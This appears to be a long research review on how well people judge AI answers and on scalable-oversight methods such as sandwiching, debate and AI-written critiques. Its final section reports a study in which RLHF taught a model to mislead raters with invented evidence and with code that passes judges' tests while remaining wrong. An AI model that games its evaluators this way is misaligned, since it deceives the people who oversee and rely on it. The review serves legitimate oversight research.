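A lack of programming knowledge can't explain this, because the developers were experts in their own code and other people usually reviewed their changes before accepting them. But to judge the time saved, they had to know how long a task would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. They recorded how long they spent on each task, but each developer had only about 15 tasks, all different, so a 19% slowdown would have been hard to see in their own records.

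As with the logic problems, people's opinion after the work was close to what they had expected before it. Outsiders also expected AI to save time. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Studies of simpler tasks suggest that the error lies in how much people expect AI to speed them up, rather than in how fast they think they work alone. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) asked people to predict how long tasks ranging from looking up information to writing content would take them, alone and with AI. Participants predicted their solo times accurately but expected to finish sooner with AI than they did. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which reports three experiments with 2,691 people in total, participants predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5.

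The 19% slowdown is now out of date. In a larger trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because developers left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Many didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason.

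The follow-up gives no new comparison between developers' estimates and their actual time savings. But if AI now saves the original developers 18% of their time, any who still believe the 20% estimate they gave in 2025 would be nearly right, even if their judgment hasn't improved.

However, current estimates may have risen as the tools improved. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times, for how much more valuable their work had become. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may be more accurate because they know about the earlier trial, or they may be overcorrecting. The survey didn't measure respondents' actual output, so we can't tell which is true.

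### Testing the idea of decoupling

Koch's explanation for such results is that AI "decouples" things that usually go together. Someone who does good work without help normally understands it, and can use its quality to judge their ability. With AI, Koch proposes, three things happen:

- The work improves much more than the person's understanding.
- The person's opinion of themselves rises roughly as much as the work improves.
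- The match between confidence and competence gets worse, or at least doesn't get better.

In the second ChatGPT study, scores rose by 3.6 and people's estimates of their joint score rose by 3.5. This fits the middle prediction almost perfectly if we treat those estimates as people's opinion of themselves. The last prediction holds only in its weaker form, since overestimation and AUC hardly changed. Koch describes decoupling as "a widening gap" and illustrates the findings of Fernandes and colleagues with a drawing in which the gap grows. A growing gap matches the first study's comparison with Jansen's participants, but not the second study, which had its own comparison group.

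The ChatGPT studies can't test the first prediction because no participants took a logic test without AI afterwards. Better evidence comes from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. According to Koch's summary, students who practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice, but 17% worse than the comparison group when they later worked without it. A version of the tutor designed to protect learning raised practice results by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

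In Koch's view, the students who did worse could also no longer tell how far their ability had slipped. This is plausible, since anyone who judged their learning by their practice results would have expected to do well on the exam. But exam scores alone don't show what students believed. A student who did 17% worse may have known that the tutor had been doing the work. To find out, researchers would have to compare students' predictions of their exam scores with their actual scores.

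Koch's idea that people infer their own ability from work done with AI fits the figures in the first ChatGPT study less well. Before the task, participants estimated that they would solve 11.64 problems on average without AI. After giving 20 answers that they believed were mostly right, they estimated 11.61. They seem to have kept the AI's contribution separate from their own, but they may just have remembered and repeated their first estimate. A longer period of AI use might also have a different effect. Koch cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was removed.

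The coding experiments are hard to reconcile with Koch's second prediction, that self-assessment follows improvements in the work. In Perry's study, participants who used AI rated their code as more secure although it was less secure, and the developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Koch could reply that people respond to how good the work looks, and code that runs on the first try looks good. But the prediction would then be hard to test without a separate measure of how good the work looks to the person judging it.

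A simpler possibility is that people rate their joint work according to what they already believe about AI. This would explain why their estimates barely change between the start and end of a task, and why they misjudge their speed with AI but not without it. Fernandes and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overestimated the benefits of a sham AI system, where there was no real improvement to notice. However, prior beliefs about AI don't explain why people who handed over both memory and judgement were underconfident.

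The two explanations lead to different predictions about better models. If people mainly go by AI's reputation, their error should depend on how that reputation compares with what the model can do. Someone who still expects 17 right answers out of 20 from a model that gets 19 would underestimate their score, even if they couldn't spot the model's one mistake.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is the closest thing to a newer version of the ChatGPT studies. People answered ten law-school logic questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by the AI, one written by an expert, or the probability the AI gave each option. The experiment examined how often people agreed with correct predictions and how often they recovered from incorrect ones. Unlike an estimated total, these measures separate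 how people handled the AI's right answers from how they handled its wrong ones.

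## Experiments in which novices and experts judge AI answers

The most direct test of the double curse is to show people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and see whether those who know the subject are better at telling them apart. For example, researchers could collect 100 of a chatbot's answers about tax law and ask several tax lawyers, who don't know where the answers came from, to identify the wrong ones. They would then show the same answers to people ranging from novices to accountants, and measure each participant's knowledge of tax law with a separate test.

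The researchers would report hit rates and false alarm rates separately for each level of knowledge, since a reader who rejects every answer catches all the errors but also rejects all the correct answers. The share of wrong answers should also be realistic. If half the answers are wrong, people who expect a chatbot to be right nine times out of ten will look far too trusting, even if that matches their everyday experience.

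None of the main experiments compares novices with experts without relying on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Several tested only members of the public or only experts. Others asked people to rate their own knowledge, which Kruger and Dunning thought novices do badly. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) gave 560 American adults a mixture of genuine AI answers, answers with minor fabrications and answers with major ones. This design can show whether people catch major errors more easily than minor ones, but not whether experts catch more than novices.

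### How well the public judges AI answers

The most careful measurements come from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). In the first of its two main experiments, 122 people each read 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some got multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high-school physics and world history, and others got trivia. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, but did not show participants that probability.

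| Model and questions | Answers that were right | People's AUC | Model's own AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.59 | 0.78 |

People judged the models' answers only a little better than chance (0.5). The models had considerably better information about which of their answers were unreliable, but their explanations didn't convey it.

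Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. This result is less informative because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so even a participant who knew from experience how often GPT-3.5 was right would have guessed too high. The selection doesn't explain the low AUCs, however, since a mixture of easy and hard questions should make it easier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

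In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations for another 179 people. The AI wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but were no better at telling which answers were right. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

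The double curse may explain why the extra words didn't help. An explanation gives readers more statements to check, but someone who knows no physics can't check statements about momentum any better than they can check the answer itself. They may still take a long explanation as a sign that the answer is well founded.

People did respond sensibly when the AI's wording was uncertain. To estimate how much this could help, the researchers reanalysed only the judgements for which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. Both calibration and discrimination were better in this subset, although nobody had used a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they could see which of the AI's answers were doubtful but didn't know what to put instead.

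An AI's stated confidence helps people judge its answers only if it is lower when the answers are wrong. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked each for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. ChatGPT got seven wrong, four of them with a confidence of 9 or 10. Perplexity got 14 wrong, nine of them with a confidence of 9 or 10. Meta AI got 19 wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 every time.

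The instructions to answer as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict may have encouraged this. John and colleagues also warn that these figures are not a formal estimate of calibration. Their paper's title also asks whether students know when legal AI is wrong, but the 380 law students in the study only answered a survey and judged none of the verdicts.

### How often people overrule the AI

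In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the AI's, which makes it possible to estimate a hit rate. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

The models were right about half the time overall, so these figures imply that people overruled roughly 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. They were somewhat more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, but their replacement answers were worse on average. This lowered accuracy only slightly because they rarely overruled the AI. Participants using GPT-3.5 got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model alone.

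### Medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how laypeople judge medical answers. They took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each AI answer. In one experiment, 96 people judged ten answers each without knowing who had written them.

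The participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones, so they caught 13% of the errors if every low-accuracy answer counts as one. They called only 81% of the doctors' answers valid. When asked how likely they were to follow the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.00 for the high-accuracy AI answers and 3.85 for the low-accuracy ones, which was not a statistically significant difference.

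Some of the answers labelled "low accuracy" may have been correct, because an answer got that label even if three physicians marked its accuracy as "maybe" and the fourth as "yes". The public may therefore have done less badly than this result suggests.

The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate the AI's and the doctors' answers without telling them which were which, they rated the two sets about equally accurate. Three of the original four rated the AI's answers lower. The two groups were made up of different physicians, so we can't be sure that knowing the source caused the difference. Still, the laypeople may have been right to accept some of the answers that the study counts against them.

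*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* reports that patients couldn't distinguish the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers to questions about inflammatory bowel disease from that of medical experts' answers.

Recognising that an AI wrote an answer is a different skill from judging whether the answer is correct or safe. In another of Shekar's experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared advice on medicines from physicians and a chatbot, even the evaluator classed as a beginner recognised 69 of the chatbot's 70 answers. The chatbot's answers were typically more than twice as long as the physicians', which may have made them easy to recognise.

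Real patients also have to get a useful answer out of the chatbot. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to name what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used one of three chatbots, and a comparison group used whatever other sources they liked.

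When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the comparison group.

The double curse can explain only part of that 60-percentage-point gap in naming conditions. If a user doesn't mention a stiff neck, the chatbot may never suggest meningitis, so the user has no right answer to recognise. If the chatbot does suggest meningitis and the user dismisses it, the user has misjudged the answer. Bean and colleagues saw both problems in the conversations. The first also involves medical knowledge, since a doctor would know to mention the stiff neck.

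### Whether people who know more catch more

Steyvers and colleagues found little sign that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were better judges. For the GPT-3.5 questions, they compared people who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right with people who expected to get fewer. The AUCs were 0.60 and 0.58, with no evidence of a difference. But the comparison relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge, and few of them were likely to be experts. Even on high-school world history, the topic participants felt most confident about, the typical person expected to get only 45% right.

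One of the first such experiments, from early 2023, gave a clearer result with physics students. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) gave university students three mechanics questions and analysed data from 97 of them. Each question came with four answers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. The researchers had written one of the four themselves, and the other three were wrong, incomplete or misleading.

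Most students had seen the easiest question and its solution a few weeks earlier. On that question, the students rated the correct answer's accuracy at 4.03 out of 5 and the faulty ones at about 2.1 on average. Before reading the answers, the students had estimated how many points they would get on each question in an exam. On the easy and medium questions, those who expected more points saw a bigger difference between the correct answer and the faulty ones. Their expectations accounted for 14% of the variation in this difference on the easy question and 11% on the medium one.

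On the hardest question, how much the students thought they knew made no difference. The question was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle after someone stirs the water. Friction with the bottom of the glass sets up a secondary current, which flows inwards along the bottom and carries the paper to the middle. An incorrect answer from ChatGPT referred to buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents". The paper's abstract says students rated this answer just as good as the correct one, but its detailed results show the correct answer scored significantly higher for accuracy.

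Most students knew little about fluid dynamics, so there may have been too few knowledgeable students for a relationship to appear. Physics staff who rated the answers in a pilot saw a bigger difference than the students on all three questions, but each question had only three to ten staff raters.

The students also saw four answers to the same question, including the right one, an advantage that chatbot users usually lack. The claim that scraps of paper float on air bubbles may convince a reader until they see a better explanation next to it.

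Radiology studies have compared people who all have some training, although they tested for errors in radiology reports rather than in a chatbot's answers. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues planted errors such as omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and a group of attending physicians and trainees caught 80.0%. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists with different amounts of experience looked for 335 errors in 300 reports and correctly identified 67%, 53% and 45%. Each of those 300 reports contained an error, so the study couldn't measure false alarms on error-free reports.

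In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers built an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors in some of its ratings, and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. About a quarter of the experts' judgements concerned planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

We can put these results on a common scale by treating each judgement as a simple yes or no, in which case the AUC is

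AUC = (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate) / 2

| Judges and task | Wrong answers they doubted | Right answers they doubted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, multiple-choice questions (Steyvers) | 22% | 14% | 0.54 |
| Public, medical answers (Shekar) | 13% | 5% | 0.54 |
| Experts, ratings of teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 0.67 |

The experts did better, as the double curse predicts, but the comparison is rough. "Doubted" means overruling the AI in the first row, calling its answer invalid in the second and disagreeing with its rating in the third. The tasks also differ, and errors in ratings of teaching videos may be easier to see than errors in medical advice.

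The experts still missed more than half of the planted errors, even though their only task was to check the ratings. Noticing an error also had little effect on whether they revised their own ratings. They did so after 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct AI ratings, although an expert who recognizes an error has no reason to revise.

### Which errors people notice

How often judges catch an AI's errors depends on the kind of error as well as on how much the judges know. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of the planted false positives, in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but 40% of the false negatives, in which it missed something that was there. This fits the idea that omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements.

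People with different kinds of knowledge also notice different errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) collects mistakes that AI systems made when answering questions about scholarly papers. The software developer on the research team mostly noticed text-processing problems, such as a failure to extract information from a document. The scientists noticed that the AI had misunderstood a basic principle or conflated two technical concepts. When ten experts evaluated answers without being told what to look for, each found at least one kind of incorrect answer.

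The developer was an expert too, but in the wrong subject for catching a scientific mistake.

The radiologists in the quality-assurance study also had different strengths. The one who found the most errors overall caught 70% of the factual errors and 62% of the interpretive ones. The other two caught more of the interpretive errors (58% and 51%) than of the factual ones (49% and 41%). This difference may be due to chance, since there were only three radiologists, but the nursing students were also much better at spotting some kinds of error than others.

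Better AI systems may also make errors that are harder to spot. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Some of the weaker systems' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, two of these systems took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional spacetime and applied them unchanged to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes, which the paper describes as subtle.

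However, a patient reader who understood none of the physics might have caught one of those subtle mistakes. The system had taken its starting values from a related paper when the question specified different ones. A novice would have had little hope of catching another of the mistakes, a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges.

### When a little knowledge hurts

Like the question about when the Earth is closest to the Sun, one of the questions that Steyvers and colleagues used could lead people who know a little to reject a right answer that a complete novice would accept. A 1.5 kg cart runs into a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it, and the question is what the two carts then have in common: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or momentum. The answer is velocity, since they are now moving together.

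GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but in one of its short explanations it wrote that velocity "is conserved in collisions". In fact, momentum is conserved. A complete novice would probably accept the answer and be right. Someone who half remembers school physics might spot the mistake and switch to momentum, which is wrong because the heavier cart has more of it. A physicist would see that the answer is right even though the explanation is wrong. So as knowledge increases, accuracy on this question could fall before it rises.

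Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people with some knowledge lose more accuracy than people with none in these experiments. The closest evidence comes from the multiple-choice experiments, where people did worse than the AI on the questions where they overruled it. They presumably thought they knew something, but the researchers didn't test their knowledge.

People who are confident in their own answer are harder to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people took advice from AI assistants. When people got no feedback on whether the advice was right, the AI changed their minds 89% of the time in an experiment where they started with low confidence, and 44% of the time in one where they started with high confidence. This resistance protects people who are right, but it would make people who are confidently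 wrong just as hard to correct.

Feedback helped people adjust to how reliable the assistant was, which they can do without learning anything about the subject. But even when they learned that the advice was consistently unhelpful, their reliance fell to about chance (21%) only if they had also been very confident in their own answer. People relied heavily on the AI from the start, following it on 83% of first trials in one experiment, so most of their trust can't have come from judging its answers during the study.

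### When the experts are wrong

Experts can also reject an AI's answer because they have made a mistake themselves. The specialists who supplied the problems for *TheoPhysEval* had worked out the solutions in advance, often by adapting calculations from their own recent papers. When the researchers first marked the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it seemed to have got several problems wrong. The specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions to those problems. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

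These judges were exceptionally well qualified. By comparing the two answers, they could tell only that someone had made a mistake, and they needed their expertise to find out who. A novice told that a leading physicist and a chatbot disagreed would probably have believed the physicist, which would have been a mistake in all of these cases.

Other physics tests have the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that existing tests had marked wrong. On three tests built from public sources, the physicists attributed only four of 152 apparent errors to the AI, and the rest to faulty questions, solutions or marking.

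Software caused much of this. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official solution was √6P/18, which is the same number. But experts also write flawed questions and solutions. Of 50 test questions in condensed matter physics that specialists had contributed, Ansari and colleagues kept 20 unchanged, repaired 29 and dropped one.

As AI systems improve, a larger share of the answers that experts reject will be right. Suppose an AI gets 98% of 1,000 questions right, and an expert catches 90% of its errors but wrongly rejects 5% of its correct answers. The expert will reject 18 wrong answers and 49 right ones, so nearly three-quarters of the rejected answers will be correct. The expert should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to check both the AI's answer and their own.

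This also makes the ideal experiment harder to run with current models. Dahlkemper's team had to add a missing condition to one of their model solutions after a physicist objected to it, and another physicist later complained that a second solution used the term "centrifugal force" imprecisely. Such flaws matter little when three answers out of four are faulty. But if the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a few mistakes in the answer key could outnumber the AI's own, and when the most perceptive judges noticed an error that the key had missed, the study would count it as a false alarm.

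## Experiments that give non-expert judges help with checking

AI developers need people who can judge answers they could not have written themselves. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. If the raters miss an error, the training rewards it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI expected that even experienced experts would soon be unable to assess models' output reliably.

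Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and many of their proposed solutions use AI to help people check AI. So far this is mostly laboratory work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing this kind of help by "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people:

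1. Researchers pick a task that the model can do better than a typical person but worse than an expert.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model, without any help from the experts.
3. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the results.

The experts can find mistakes that the non-experts would have missed. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same three roles for software projects, where the non-expert can't fully specify the program they want or reliably check the one they get.

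*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. Others had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it. Both groups could ask a chatbot anything.

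| | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: confidence | Stories: accuracy | Stories: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 54% | 49% | 38% |
| Chatbot alone (best method) | 66% | – | 67% | – |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 80% | 77% | 75% |

People with the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone, and their average confidence was within five points of their accuracy. But their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues combined four people's answers to each exam question, weighting them by confidence. Of the 100 combined answers, 84 had the maximum confidence, and 19% of those were wrong. They made up about 16 of the 22 errors. For the stories, about 11 of the 14 errors had the maximum confidence. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them.

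The experiment had only four people per task after the researchers removed the best performer from each group of five. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which ordinary users rarely do, so they could find out which ways of questioning the chatbot worked.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a later reanalysis by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, cast doubt on whether the gains came from successful checking. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This can produce better scores than either the person or the chatbot would get alone, even if nobody recognises a bad answer. It helps less as models correctly answer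 more of the questions that people know.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered first on their own and then after talking to a chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right. The chatbot's original answer was right for three of each person's four questions. People got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot, but they would have got 75% right by accepting its original answer every time.

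When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people chose the right one in 72 of 192 cases (38%). The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers, so they were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With two options and a chatbot that was right three-quarters of the time, they would have been more accurate than the chatbot only if they had been more than three times as likely.

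In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Novices can catch some errors by cross-examining a chatbot, but these participants lost more by doubting its correct answers than they gained by catching errors.

### Debate and consultancy

A novice who can't find an error might still recognise it when someone else points it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI could do the pointing out, in a debate with the first. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a version of this with questions about science-fiction stories:

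1. Two copies of a model read the story. The judge sees only a question and two possible answers.
2. Each copy has to defend a different answer, so one of them argues for the wrong one.
3. Both write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They then read each other's arguments and respond, for three rounds in all.
4. They can quote the story, and software marks the quotations that really appear in it.
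5. The judge chooses an answer and states a level of confidence.

Khan and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

Human judges got 60% right with only the question, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. In earlier research, people who could read the stories got 89% right on similar questions. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who just read a transcript. In debates without questioning, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their answers, and 94% of those answers were right.

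In consultancy, judges made mistakes mainly when the consultant defended the wrong answer, because they often failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply those quotations. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

The 21 human judges had been trained and selected, so untrained people might do worse. Consultancy is also a harsh comparison, since few people use a chatbot that is wrong half the time. When Khan and colleagues gave a language model the full story, it chose the right answer 92.5% of the time. Someone who accepted all of that model's answers would probably have done better than the people judging debates. Debate is meant for models that might be trying to mislead, where accepting every answer isn't safe. For a user with an ordinary chatbot,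 the more relevant comparison is between debate and accepting the chatbot's answer.

More recent work with human raters suggests that the form of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the examples the AI got wrong. Showing raters two contrasting verdicts, as in a debate, seemed to reduce this over-reliance on the AI.

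### Lacking a text or lacking a skill

Khan's judges were non-experts only because they had not read the story. They could understand English prose and reason about characters' motives, so a quotation could supply the information they lacked. If a debater claims that the captain left the ship out of fear, and the opponent quotes the captain volunteering to leave, the judge can see who is probably right. Khan and colleagues point out that future models may instead be better than their judges at reasoning. They also warn that without checked quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story.

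A quotation helps much less when the judge lacks a skill. If two models disagree about whether a line in a proof follows from the one before, both can quote the two lines accurately, and a judge who doesn't know the mathematics still can't tell which model is right. Either model could explain the mathematics, but then the judge has to decide which explanation to believe.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on topics that most people know little about, instead of hiding a text from them. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Participants chose a statement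 from a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. This is encouraging for debate, since nobody had checked the quotations for these judges. But 53 of 92 people answered correctly after the debate, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin (95% interval about 47% to 68%). People who read debates also started out less accurate than those who had a consultant, so they had more room to improve.

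High confidence was a sign of accuracy here too, but a weaker one than in Khan's experiment. Among people who read a debate on the question they were answering, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Combining several people's answers, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy, but group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

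In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed disputed factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time after debates, again more often than with consultancy. But people in both studies were judging facts. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because they required many steps of reasoning.

Recchia's questions on law, medicine and Lojban come closer to testing what happens when people lack a skill. Half the participants read an argument for each answer before talking to the chatbot. They were more accurate than the others when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, but not reliably more accurate overall (73% against 69%). Their stated probabilities also matched the truth slightly less well. Reading both sides seems to have made people less willing to follow the chatbot, which can also lead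 them to reject correct answers.

Other researchers have used weak AI models as judges, which lets them show the judge the whole problem and vary how capable it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) takes this approach and, according to Carro and colleagues, found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But judges much weaker than the debaters don't always benefit. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48% after it read the debates. People may respond differently, and none of these experiments compares more and less skilled people judging the same debates.

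### Critiques written by AI

An AI can also help by listing possible problems in an answer. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for computer code. It quotes part of the code and describes what is wrong with it.

One example uses a task from Perry's experiment on insecure code. A program must open files only if they are in the folder "/safedir", and ChatGPT's solution tests whether the file's location starts with those characters. CriticGPT's critique was that someone could get round this test by giving another folder a similar name. A novice might never have thought of that, but can see that "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir". A good critique can therefore help novices check for dangers they didn't know about.

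To test CriticGPT, contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues noticed that reviewers sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, but thought a bigger reason for the gap was that people wrote shorter reviews. On errors that models had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

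CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

These people knew how to program, and they often deleted CriticGPT's comments. A novice would have more trouble deciding which ones to delete, because judging a critique can take the same skill as judging the code. If a comment is that a function fails on empty lists, the novice can run it on an empty list. If the comment is that the code might fail when two users save a file at the same moment, the novice may have no way to tell and could break working code by trying to fix it.

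McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers to many kinds of questions that one human rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from a separate sample. There was also no answer key, so the critiques may have led some people to mark down good answers.

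When a critique is itself hard to judge, another AI can criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this worked in experiments with people, perhaps because each round moves attention from details to more general principles. If so, the method would help only novices who understand those principles.

### When training makes errors harder to see

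People may have the text and the skill they need to check an answer but lack the time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced readers three minutes to judge a model's answers about a long passage, and student programmers ten minutes to judge its code. The readers could see the passage, and the programmers could run the code. The researchers compared the model's output before and after training it to get higher ratings from an automatic stand-in for human raters.

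| Task and stand-in | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Passages, trained on general chatbot ratings | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Code, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Training the model made people approve of its output more often but barely improved the output's accuracy. In the first row, people judged the trained model's output less accurately than they would have by tossing a coin. People were still trying after the training, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

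The trained model's wrong answers about passages contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs often passed every one of the three to five tests a judge wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the judges had to rely more on their tests. Running the code is one of the better checks a novice has, but it had become less informative.

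Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the automatic rater never saw the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding convincing but not for being true. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which they estimate was too little to answer about 88% of the questions. They reran one of the two passage experiments with the full text, a newer model and different prompts, and training raised accuracy to above 70%.

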